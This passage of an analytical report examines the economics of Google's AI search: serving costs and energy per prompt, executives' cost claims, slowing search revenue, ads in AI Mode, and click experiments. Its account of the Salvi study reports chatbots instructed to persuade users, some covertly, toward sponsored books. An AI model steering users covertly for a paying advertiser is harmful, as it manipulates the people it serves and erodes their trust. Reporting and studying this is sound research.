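Prices have fallen sharply since then. A 50-word answer (about 67 tokens), with a question and instructions totalling 100 tokens, costs about 0.013 cents on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including Google's margin. That is roughly a thirtieth of the 2023 estimate. But the boot answer in the table costs 0.40 cents on the same model, slightly more than analysts expected an AI answer to cost in 2023. It costs this much because an answer that draws on ten web pages uses about 65 times as many tokens as the short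 reply Morgan Stanley assumed.

Google's search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year. A total cost of $6 billion would be 2.4% of that, and $36 billion would be 14%. At today's revenue, even the 2023 worst case would not wipe out Google's profits, though it would hurt them badly.

### Google's measurement of energy per prompt

Outsiders had to guess at the hardware, the model and the length of the answers. Google can measure how much electricity its machines use, and in August 2025 it published a result for its chatbot, the Gemini app. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

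The researchers, all of them at Google, first identified every language model behind the app, including the supporting models that classify prompts and decide where to send them. They then recorded the power that the machines running these models drew, adding the machines that stood idle in reserve and the data centres' overhead for cooling and power conversion. Dividing by the number of prompts gave an average for each model. The 0.24 watt-hours break down as follows:

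| | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

Google's researchers would have got 0.10 watt-hours instead of 0.24 if they had counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres. Many published estimates leave out idle machines and cooling, so they aren't directly comparable with Google's figure. In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 watt-hours, based on the specifications of Nvidia's A100 chips and assumptions about prompt length. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a newer ChatGPT model on newer chips, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 without explaining what it covered. The three 2025 figures are close, which suggests that Google's is not a fluke, even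 though outsiders can't repeat its measurement.

Elsworth and colleagues also found that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. Improvements to the models reduced it by a factor of 23, and better use of the machines by a factor of 1.4. The median prompt therefore used about 8 watt-hours at the start of that period, more than twice de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT, so part of the improvement may reflect how inefficient the app was in 2024.

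The fall also depends on an unusual definition of the median. The researchers ranked the models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and used that model's average as the median. If 60% of prompts go to a large model and Google moves a fifth of all prompts from it to a small one, the median switches from the large model's average to the small model's, though most users get the same service as before. The 33-fold figure fairly describes how the typical prompt changed, but Google's electricity bill per prompt did not necessarily fall by the same factor.

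An electricity bill depends on the average energy per prompt rather than the median. Suppose nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth prompt, requesting a long report, uses 5. The median is 0.2, but the average is 0.68. The paper describes this kind of skew, with small groups of long prompts consuming a disproportionate amount of energy, and therefore uses the median to describe a typical user.

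Energy is also only a small part of the cost, and the chips cost much more. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the median prompt's 0.24 watt-hours cost 0.002 cents, or about 2 cents per thousand prompts. If equipment costs $30,000 for every kilowatt it draws and runs constantly for six years, it costs 57 cents per kilowatt-hour used, about seven times the price of the electricity. On those assumptions, the median prompt costs about 0.016 cents in electricity and equipment, nearly 90% of it for equipment.

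Even that figure should not be used as the cost of an AI Mode search. Many people ask the Gemini app to rewrite an email or explain a word, which needs no web pages, while AI Mode is built to search the web and feed what it finds into the model. The measurement also excludes images, video and the network outside Google's data centres, and it predates the Gemini 3 models, which Google has since put into search. The paper is strong evidence against the larger 2023 estimates of what a simple AI reply would cost, but it provides little evidence about the cost of a complicated question with five searches and two follow-ups.

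### Google's statements about serving costs

Since the energy paper, Pichai has reported lower costs three times. In February 2026, he said that Google had cut "Gemini serving unit costs" by 78% over 2025. In April, he said on the *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that the cost of "core AI responses" in search had fallen by more than 30% since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. In July, he said that the cost of AI Mode responses was the lowest since launch.

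The first figure is the largest but covers Gemini as a whole. Its meaning also depends on what a "unit" is, which Pichai did not define. If a unit is a token, and answers doubled in length during the year, the cost per answer fell by only 56%.

The April statement is about search, but the 30% drop is measured from just after Google moved AI Overviews and AI Mode to a more capable model, Gemini 3. That move may have raised the cost of each answer, so answers might still have cost more after the drop than before the move. The record low in the July statement means that AI Mode answers must now cost less than they did before Gemini 3, though the statement gives no figure for the difference.

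The 78% and 30% figures cover different products and may overlap in time, since AI Mode got Gemini 3 before the end of 2025, so they can't be multiplied together. All three statements describe falling costs, and developer prices since 2023 support them. Alphabet makes such statements to investors, so its executives face legal risk if the statements are misleading, but they are free to choose the measures that look best.

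### How Google makes answers cheaper

The largest savings probably come from using smaller models. A model with fewer parameters needs less computing for each token but tends to make more mistakes. Google reduces these mistakes through distillation, or training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Elsworth and colleagues say the Flash and Flash-Lite models were made this way. A related design, mixture of experts, activates only a few parts of a large model for each token. According to the same paper, this reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

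Google can also choose a model for each question. If it sent 80% of questions to Flash-Lite and 20% to Argon, the average answer in the earlier example would cost 1.5 cents instead of 6. The hard questions sent to Argon would still account for almost 80% of the total cost, so a small error in judging which questions are hard would be expensive.

Batching lets many users share the work of fetching a model's parameters from memory. Suppose this takes a chip 10 milliseconds. The chip can generate one token for a single user in that time, or one for each of 50 users in only slightly more. Larger batches slow down each answer, but small models are faster, so Google can put more users in a batch without making them wait too long. Using a small model therefore also increases the savings from batching.

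Another method, speculative decoding, can produce several tokens per round instead of one. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. When the predictions are right, the large model skips several rounds. Google also stores numbers with fewer digits where this doesn't make the answers worse, which saves memory and energy.

Caching, which made the follow-up questions cheaper, can save more in search than in a private chatbot, because thousands of people may look up the same fact on the same day. A search engine can generate one summary and show it to all of them at almost no extra cost. This works better for AI Overviews, which often answer short, common queries, than for AI Mode, where long questions are rarely identical.

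Google's own chips, the TPUs, save money because Google avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin and can design its chips and models to suit each other. Pichai said in April that TPU 8i, a new chip for running models, delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation. The same work therefore costs about 44% less. Google's average cost falls more slowly because it keeps servers for about six years, so older chips still handle part of the traffic.

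Cooling and other data-centre overhead add only 9% to the electricity that Google's machines use, according to Elsworth and colleagues, so even eliminating that overhead would hardly change the cost of an answer.

Finally, Google can choose not to generate an answer. Someone who types "facebook login" wants a link, and an AI summary would cost money without helping. If Google showed AI Overviews on a quarter of searches instead of all of them, it would avoid three-quarters of the cost. A rival chatbot has no list of links to show instead. But Google has less freedom to skip the answer in AI Mode, where the user has asked for one, and it loses more of that freedom as it merges AI Mode with the rest of search.

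### Why the total can rise while each answer gets cheaper

A fall in unit cost reduces the bill only if usage grows more slowly. With a 78% reduction, the total still rises if Google processes more than 4.5 times as many tokens. With a 30% reduction, growth of 43% is enough. In the following hypothetical case, the cost per token falls by 78% in a year, while the number of answers quadruples and each answer uses twice as many tokens:

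| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.22 |
| Cost per answer | 1.0 cents | 0.44 cents |
| Total cost | $1.0 billion | $1.76 billion |

An executive could truthfully tell investors that answers had become 56% cheaper, even though the total bill had grown by 76%.

Growth on this scale is plausible. AI Mode reached one billion monthly users within a year. By February, the average American user's daily AI Mode queries had doubled since launch, and a significant share of queries now lead to a follow-up. Outside search, the number of tokens that developers process through Google's models roughly tripled, from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to about 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

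Models have also become more expensive within the same product line. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, according to Morph, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 and $2.50. The boot answer would cost 0.14 cents on the old model and 0.55 cents on the new one, almost four times as much. The new model is more capable, and Google scheduled it to replace the older and larger Gemini 2.5 Flash at the same price. So an answer of the same quality doesn't become more expensive, but Google can spend its savings on better answers instead of keeping them as profit. It has a reason to do so as long as users can compare its answers with a rival's.

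The accounts for 2025 fit this pattern. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai announced the 78% fall in unit costs, and Ashkenazi then reported that the company's cost of revenues, excluding traffic acquisition costs, had risen 13% to $29.2 billion. She listed depreciation of technical infrastructure first among the causes. This total rose even though answers became cheaper, but it covers the whole company, so it can't show whether AI search became more expensive overall.

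Developer prices give a rough idea of what AI search might cost. If AI Mode answered one billion questions a day like the one about boots, the annual cost before retrieval would be $1.5 billion at Flash-Lite prices, or 0.6% of search revenue. At Argon prices it would be $22 billion, or almost 9%. Google's cost should be lower in both cases because it doesn't pay its own margin. The choice of model changes the bill by a factor of 15, far more than the 30% saving Pichai reported in April, so whether AI Mode stays cheap depends heavily on how often a small model is good enough.

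## What AI searches earn: Google's advertising figures and statements

Google doesn't publish what its AI searches earn or what they cost, so outsiders have to infer the earnings from figures for search as a whole and from executives' remarks.

### Search revenue growth

Search revenue growth sped up until early 2026 and then slowed:

| Quarter | Search revenue compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
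| Q3 2025 | +14.5% |
| Q4 2025 | +17% |
| Q1 2026 | +19% |
| Q2 2026 | +17% |
| Q3 2026 | +12% |

The first figure comes from a Register article that Slashdot reproduced in *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Pichai announced the next three on earnings calls. Xinhua reported the last, which brought search revenue to $63.35 billion.

Google expanded AI Mode worldwide in October 2025, and search revenue grew faster in the next two quarters. In April 2026 Pichai credited the older AI Overviews with driving the overall growth of search. If AI answers always reduced ad revenue, growth should have slowed sooner. So if AI searches caused the slowdown, something must have changed by the summer.

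AI Mode may have become large enough to affect revenue per search. Another possible explanation is the merger of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Pichai described in July as recent. An AI Overview appears on a results page that has its own ads, while AI Mode has fewer places for them. If the merger moved more people from AI Overviews to AI Mode, revenue per search would have fallen even though neither product had changed. This is a guess, because Google hasn't said how many people moved.

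The slowdown also looks larger than it was because the latest quarter is compared with a stronger one. Search revenue grew about 12% in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.5% in the third. Measured over two years, growth slowed from about 31% (1.12 × 1.17) to 28% (1.145 × 1.12), a drop of three percentage points instead of five.

Search revenue was almost the same, however, in the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas it rose by about 4% between the same two quarters of 2025. The second-quarter 2026 figure, about $63.4 billion, is calculated by applying 17% growth to the $54.2 billion that Search brought in a year earlier.

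Search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time because Google Cloud's revenue doubled. Search made up about 65% of Alphabet's non-Cloud revenue in both 2025 and 2026. Some press reports treated the drop in search's overall share as a bad sign, including *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026), which cited the New York Times for the drop.

### Fewer additional clicks, at the same rise in price

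Alphabet's quarterly filing shows where growth slowed. Rijo quotes its figures for the third quarter and for the first nine months of 2026:

| Change from a year earlier | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Cost-per-click | +4% | +4% |
| Revenue growth these imply | +12% | +15% |

The bottom row combines the two changes. Because the nine-month figures include the weaker third quarter, clicks must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. Click growth fell by four or five percentage points in the third quarter, while the price of a click kept rising at about the same rate.

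Search revenue excludes ads on other companies' websites and apps, but AI answers could affect those ads too, because a user who gets an answer from Google may not visit the site it came from. In the third quarter, Google showed 14% fewer ads on these partner sites and apps and charged 14% more for each. Its business with websites shrank, though its business with apps grew. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that revenue from partners still rose 1.4%, to $7.45 billion. Google passes most of this money to the partners, so a drop in visits to websites hurts their owners more than it hurts Google.

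### What executives said in October 2026

On the October earnings call, Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, named lower monetisation in AI Mode as one reason for slower growth. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that he also cited currency movements and changes in advertiser spending. He did not say how much less an AI Mode search earns.

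The Register and Landymore mention only AI Mode, which makes Schindler's admission sound more damaging than it was. If search revenue had kept growing at 17%, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher in the quarter. AI Mode is therefore costing Google around $11 billion a year in lost growth if it explains the whole shortfall, and less than $4 billion if it explains a third. Both amounts are within the $1.5 billion to $22 billion a year that serving a billion AI Mode questions a day would cost at developer prices.

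The click figures help to judge Schindler's three reasons. A weaker euro reduces the dollars Google earns from each click in Germany, but not the number of clicks. Currency movements should therefore appear in cost-per-click, whose growth did not slow. They could still have mattered if advertisers' bids in local currencies rose enough to hide the effect. Changes in advertiser spending could appear in either cost-per-click or the number of clicks, since lower bids reduce the price and advertisers who leave reduce the number of ads to click on.

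Lower monetisation in AI Mode fits the figures better, because searches with fewer ads produce fewer paid clicks. But a weaker market for shopping searches would produce much the same figures. Paid clicks also include clicks outside Google's search pages, so part of the slowdown may be unrelated to search.

Pichai called the growth in queries the fastest in five years but, as Abu-Fadel points out, gave no figure, so outsiders can't calculate how ad clicks and revenue per search changed. If queries grew by more than 8%, users clicked on fewer ads per search than a year earlier, and growth above 12% would mean that Google also earned less per search.

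Some of the extra queries probably came from the football World Cup, which ran into the third quarter. Pichai had said in July that search usage reached a record during the tournament. The same quarter of 2025 had no World Cup, and people checking scores are rarely about to buy anything.

### Why AI Mode can earn less than AI Overviews

In 2025, Schindler told investors that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary results. His statement about AI Mode is consistent with this, because the two products leave different amounts of room for ads. Google can show ads above, below or inside an AI Overview, and users can still scroll through the rest of the results page, whereas in AI Mode the answer replaces that page.

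The earlier claim is also hard to check. Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and many are factual questions that never carried many ads. A fair test would show the Overview to half of the people who type the same query and compare what Google earns from each half. Comparing all searches that have an Overview with all those that don't would mix the effect of the Overview with differences in how much the queries earn anyway. Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which comparison Schindler meant.

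AI Mode also earned little because Google sold ads in it only in the United States until 28 October 2026, although people around the world were using it. For example, if 30 of every 100 AI Mode searches were American and each earned 0.8 times as much as an average ordinary search, while the other 70 earned nothing, the average across all 100 would be 0.24. If Google then earned 0.4 on each of those 70, the average would more than double, to 0.52, without any change in how people use AI Mode.

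Follow-up questions probably also lowered the average, since Google introduced ads for them in the United States only in late October. If a user asked three questions and only the first answer could carry ads, that answer would have to earn three times the usual amount to match three ordinary searches.

The gap Schindler described therefore existed partly because Google chose to hold back ads. His statement can't show how much AI Mode would earn if Google ran ads on every commercial question in every country.

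### Extra searches and replaced searches

Schindler also told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental". This claim matters because the same growth in searches can produce very different revenue. Suppose Google starts with 100 ordinary searches that earn 1 each, and that an AI search earns 0.4:

| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 100 | 104 | 90 |
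| AI searches | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| All searches | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Revenue | 100 | 110.4 | 102 |
| Revenue per search | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Searches grow by 20% in both cases, so Pichai could announce the same query growth. But revenue grows by 10.4% in case A and only 2% in case B, where people have moved some of their ordinary searches to AI Mode.

Schindler's claim would also be true in case B. Ordinary searches fell by 10, so 10 of the 30 AI searches are replacements and the other 20, or two-thirds, are incremental. That share may be too high, because ordinary searches might have grown to 104 without AI Mode, as they did in case A. AI Mode would then have replaced 14 ordinary searches, and only 16 of the 30 AI searches, or 53%, would be incremental. Most AI Mode searches would still be incremental, but AI Mode would have reduced revenue, because Google earns 102 with it and would have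 earned 104 without it.

There is a simple rule behind these results. AI Mode adds revenue only if the average AI search earns more than this amount:

share of AI searches that are replacements × earnings of a replaced search

If an AI search earns 40% as much as a search it replaces, more than 60% of AI searches must be incremental, rather than replacements, for total revenue to rise. Schindler's "majority" could mean 51% or 95%, so it doesn't establish whether the share is above 60%.

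The effect on revenue also depends on which searches AI Mode replaces. If it mostly replaces product comparisons that earned 2 each, at least 80% of its searches must be incremental for Google to break even. If it mostly replaces trivia questions that never carried ads, it adds revenue at almost any incremental share. AI Mode questions tend to be long, so people seem to use it for complicated matters, but length doesn't show whether they are researching expensive purchases or writing school essays.

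The way Google counts queries may also make AI Mode look better. Someone who used to search once for "waterproof hiking boots" might now ask AI Mode three questions about them. One question replaces the old search and the other two are incremental, though the person still wants only one pair of boots. If each question earns 0.4 times as much as the old search, the three together earn 1.2 times as much. If each earns 0.3 times as much, they earn only 0.9 times as much. In either case, Google has to compute three answers instead of one list of links.

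In July, Pichai had made the weaker claim that AI Mode was increasing the total number of search queries. That is true if any AI Mode searches are additional. Schindler's version is more informative, but neither man said what share of AI Mode searches are additional, which would decide the question.

### How Google could test the claim

Google could settle the matter by hiding AI Mode from a random group of users for several months and comparing ad revenue per user in that group with that of everyone else. The group needs to be random because people who choose AI Mode may already search more than others. The comparison has to use revenue per user because revenue per search falls in both cases in the table. The experiment has to run for months because people take time to change their habits.

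Google may have tried something similar. On 30 October a user posted a screenshot of the search bar without its AI Mode button, according to Rijo's *Is AI Mode doomed?* (2026). Barry Schwartz of the trade site Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change, but said Google runs such tests on small groups of searchers to compare them with everyone else.

The evidence for the missing button is a single user's report, and Google hasn't commented. Some news sites still presented it as an established test, and one linked it to the fall in the share price. A test that removed the button would also show less than the experiment described above, because users can reach AI Mode in other ways. Rijo found no sign that Google was giving up on AI Mode, since it had extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in the same week.

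Outsiders can't run this experiment, but it would help them a great deal to know the growth rate of queries, the share that go to AI Mode, and AI Mode's revenue in countries where it carries ads. With these figures, an analyst could at least work out whether ordinary searches are still growing. If they are, most of AI Mode's use is probably additional, but if they are shrinking, Google is closer to case B.

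Comparing countries that got AI Mode ads in October with similar countries that did not would show how much the ads bring in. AI Mode was already available in both groups, so the comparison would not show how many ordinary searches it has replaced.

### Ads in AI Mode

According to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026), the ads in AI Mode are sponsored listings that appear alongside the answer, and Google has promised to label them clearly. They come from campaigns that businesses already run on Google. In a Search campaign, the advertiser writes text ads for the kinds of query it wants to target. In a Shopping campaign, a retailer supplies a list of products with pictures and prices. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser supplies a budget and material for ads, and Google's software decides where to show them.

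*Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the ten new countries as Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom are due to follow before the end of 2026. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes the list so far as English-only, which may change when Brazil and Mexico are added. The list includes no European Union members, so the version of AI Mode that Gerke's German readers use still earns nothing from ads.

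The expansion will probably increase searches proportionally more than revenue. India has a very large number of internet users, but advertisers pay far less per click there than in the United States. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom are much smaller markets but more valuable to advertisers.

Google calls the ads on follow-up questions multi-turn ads. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, saw them when he tried AI Mode on 6 November. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes a conversation that day in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two of the answers. Rijo also reports such ads after as many as four follow-ups.

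Advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode, and Google doesn't tell them which question in a conversation led to a click. The lack of an opt-out gives Google a full set of bidders for AI Mode from the start. But it also makes AI Mode harder to value, because separate bids would show what shops think a click there is worth. A shop that gets poor results from AI Mode may cut its whole budget, which would also reduce what Google earns from ordinary search. Google's automated bidding could prevent this by bidding less for weak AI Mode clicks, but the shop would have to trust Google to do so.

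### Whether early questions can earn more later

Schindler expects AI Mode to earn more because many of its questions are "upper funnel". Marketers describe customers as moving through a funnel, from the many who are only curious to the few who are ready to buy. "What do I need for a week of walking in Scotland?" is an upper-funnel question, while "waterproof boots size 10 wide" comes from someone close to buying. Schindler told investors that upper-funnel questions allow Google to reach "new, high-value commercial intent".

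This is plausible because a person who has not yet chosen a brand is easier to influence than one who has, and companies already pay to reach undecided people on television and YouTube. Google also learns more from a long question. A shop that specialises in wide boots might pay well to reach someone who mentions wide feet, a wet climate and a budget of $150, even if it would never bid on the word "Scotland".

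Google went through a similar change in the early 2010s, when people began to search on phones, where advertisers at first paid less per click. Its average cost-per-click fell for several years, but its advertising revenue kept growing. The comparison has limits, because a phone search still produced a list of links and ads, while AI Mode changes the answer itself and gives users less reason to click on anything. Independent researchers have measured this effect.

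The case against Schindler's view starts from what a click is worth to an advertiser. Suppose a shop makes $40 of profit on a pair of boots. If one in 20 people who click on its ad buys a pair, the shop can pay up to $2 per click. If the ad appears when people are starting their research and only one in 100 buys, it can pay at most 40 cents. Google would then need five times as many clicks to earn the same amount.

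Early ads may also take money from later ones. Someone who needs one pair of boots will buy one pair, however many ads they see. If a shop pays for an early click, it has less reason to bid high when the same person searches again. Ads on early questions add to Google's total ad revenue only if they persuade people to buy more, or if they attract money that businesses would have spent on television, social media or other websites.

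Commentators in November doubted that Google could close the gap easily. Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, argued that Google's plan depends on a business model it has never made work. Forrester considered all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown temporary. Currency movements and cuts in advertising budgets can reverse without any action by Google, but the effect of AI Mode grows as people use the product more, until Google raises what an AI search earns or the shift away from ordinary search ends.

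Landymore's article cites Marshall Evans, a marketer who works with small businesses, who told The New York Times that he now spends $500 a month on search ads for one client, down from $2,000 a year earlier. He has moved the money to services such as Reddit and the streaming platform Tubi, and he complained that AI takes up too much of the results page. This is only one client, in a year when paid clicks across Google rose by 11% over nine months. But if many small advertisers did the same, Google's ad auctions would have fewer bidders, which would also hurt its revenue from searches without AI answers.

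The new ads did not affect the third-quarter figures, because Google introduced them four weeks after the quarter ended. The fourth quarter will include about two months of multi-turn ads in the United States and of AI Mode ads in the first ten countries. Its growth rate will be a poor measure of the ads' success, because Alphabet will be comparing it with a quarter in which search revenue grew 17%, so growth could slow again even if AI Mode starts to earn more. Paid clicks will be a better measure, especially if Alphabet also reports how fast queries are growing.

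## What users and advertisers do when AI answers appear: experiments and tracking studies

Most outside researchers who study AI answers count clicks on unpaid links, because they want to know whether the answers take visitors away from publishers. Those clicks are a poor measure of Alphabet's income, since Google keeps only a small share of the money from ads on publishers' websites. Google loses much money only if AI answers stop people from clicking on ads in the search results.

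The term "zero-click search" can hide the difference between paid and unpaid clicks. Some researchers use it for any search without a click on an unpaid link. By that definition, a search counts as zero-click if the user clicks only on an ad, even though Google gets paid for that click.

### Hiding AI Overviews from some users

The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop to install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 used Google as normal, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Over two weeks, the first two groups made about 70,000 searches, and Google chose to show an AI Overview on about 42% of them.

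| Clicks per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid links, searches that trigger an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Ads, searches that trigger an Overview | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unpaid links, other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Ads, other searches | 0.05 | 0.06 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links by 38% where they appeared. On other searches the two groups behaved almost alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that when the researchers later swapped the groups, the behaviour reversed. In June the researchers revised the 38% figure to 39.8%.

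The experiment showed no change in clicks on ads. One likely reason is that Google showed AI Overviews on 53% of the informational searches in the experiment but on only 6% of the transactional ones, where people want to buy or book something. Another is that Google sometimes places ads above the Overview, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, so the Overview does not always push ads down the page.

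But ad clicks are rare. The searches that triggered an Overview led to only about 600 ad clicks in the two groups combined, and Agarwal and Sen warn that they could have missed a small effect. The experiment makes it unlikely that Overviews reduce ad clicks as much as they reduce unpaid clicks, but it can't rule out a loss of 10%. It also excluded phones, which account for about two-thirds of Google searches.

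Satisfaction with search averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not people saw AI Overviews, although Google (2025) had said that people who use them are happier with their results. The researchers asked about satisfaction only at the end of the study, and Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that people might not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later.

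The experiment conflicts more clearly with what Google has told publishers. Liz Reid, its head of search, has said AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which a user opens a page and quickly leaves. If so, the extra visits that websites received when the extension hid the Overviews should have been shorter, but about 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds.

Agarwal and Sen also concluded that Overviews don't change how often people search, but their experiment was too small to detect the effect that Google reported. Google compared two groups of its own users over several months and reported over 10% more usage for the kinds of query that show Overviews. An increase of 10% on 42% of searches would be about 4 extra searches in two weeks for a person who makes 98. In the experiment, people without Overviews made 5 fewer searches than the others, which is close to Google's figure,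 but the margin of error was about 17 either way.

### Experiments with conversational search

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked on 0.36 external links per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people who used Google as normal. The AI Mode group rated their search experience at about 3 out of 5. Many dropped out, and some installed other software to escape AI Mode, so those who stayed probably disliked it less than average. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

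Participants gave AI Mode a low rating partly because the extension sent every search to it, including those where they only wanted to reach a particular website. Most people who use AI Mode choose it for questions that suit it. The result is therefore more relevant to Google's plans to merge the two kinds of search, which would give users less choice, than to how people use AI Mode now.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* reports similar results from a 2026 experiment in which people looked for a live event with a search page, a chatbot or a combination of the two. Those who had only the chatbot took longer, were less satisfied and put a lower value on the event they chose. The lower value would worry advertisers, who can't bid as much for customers who will pay less.

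Neither experiment varied the advertising, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did, with 2,012 e-book readers. Each reader chose one book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one |
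|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% |

The small difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Google's current ads in AI Mode are labelled listings beside the answer. They most resemble the second row, so the experiment gives little reason to expect them to work better than ordinary search ads. The large gains came when the chatbot's replies included arguments for the product. Search Engine Journal reports that Google is testing two formats that place ads inside AI Mode's answers, but that does not mean Gemini will produce arguments for a product because a shop has paid.

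Persuasion also has limits as a source of income. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar in place of their book, they found no significant difference between the groups in how many kept it. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it more. A publisher might still pay well to take a sale from a rival, and Google could earn more even if total sales stayed the same. But when the researchers revealed the promotion, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. By selling this kind of persuasion, Google would risk the trust that makes its answers useful to advertisers.

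### Tracking studies and the selection problem

Tracking studies record what people do without changing what they see. The best known is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. The study tracked 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different searches produced an AI Overview.

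| Share of visits to results pages | With AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| User ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Users clicked a source inside the Overview in only 1% of visits. The researchers counted a session as over if the user left the browser for at least five seconds, so the second row includes people who just switched to another app. They had no separate category for ad clicks.

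Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. One weakness is that Pew collected the results pages in April, weeks after the March searches, and had to assume that the same Overviews had appeared then. Random errors in that assumption would make searches with and without Overviews look more alike, so Pew would understate the difference.

A more serious problem is that Google decides which searches get an Overview. Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 64.7% of the questions but 9.5% of the other queries. An ordinary results page can also answer many questions, so people who ask them might have clicked less even without an Overview.

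The gap that Pew found remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of queries and for differences between people, but these adjustments can't capture everything about what a user wants. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides a better check, because one group never saw Overviews. In that group, searches that would have triggered an Overview averaged 0.61 unpaid clicks, against 0.66 for other searches. Selection was therefore a small problem for unpaid clicks, and most of Pew's gap is probably real.

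In the same check, searches that would have triggered an Overview had two-thirds fewer ad clicks than other searches (0.02 against 0.06), although nobody in the group saw an Overview. Researchers running a tracking study could easily have attributed this gap to AI.

Researchers can also compare the same websites before and after Google introduced Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages, which Overviews presumably did not affect at the time. Xu and colleagues cite their estimate as a traffic loss of about 15%. This is not a loss for Google, because Wikipedia carries no ads. Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) reports a larger loss, 58% of clicks, for the top unpaid result on 300,000 queries. Ahrefs sells marketing software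 to the websites concerned, and its comparison with 2023 also includes the effects of other changes to the results page. Agarwal and Sen found a drop of about 48% for the top result.

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) covers all US searches, using browsing data from the firm Similarweb. From January to April 2026, 68% ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024. Clicks on ads increased, and the share of searches that led to another search rose by 7.2 percentage points. SparkToro sells audience research and is promoting a book on marketing without clicks, but it discloses that the 2024 figures came from a different group of users, many of whom blocked ads, and that it had to estimate ad clicks on phones. The reported growth in ad clicks is therefore weak evidence that Google earns more per search.

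Chatbots send people to other websites even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries on US desktop computers led to another site, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The gap per question may be larger, because one session can contain several questions. They also found that people made fewer conventional searches after starting to use ChatGPT.

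### Advertisers' click rates and prices

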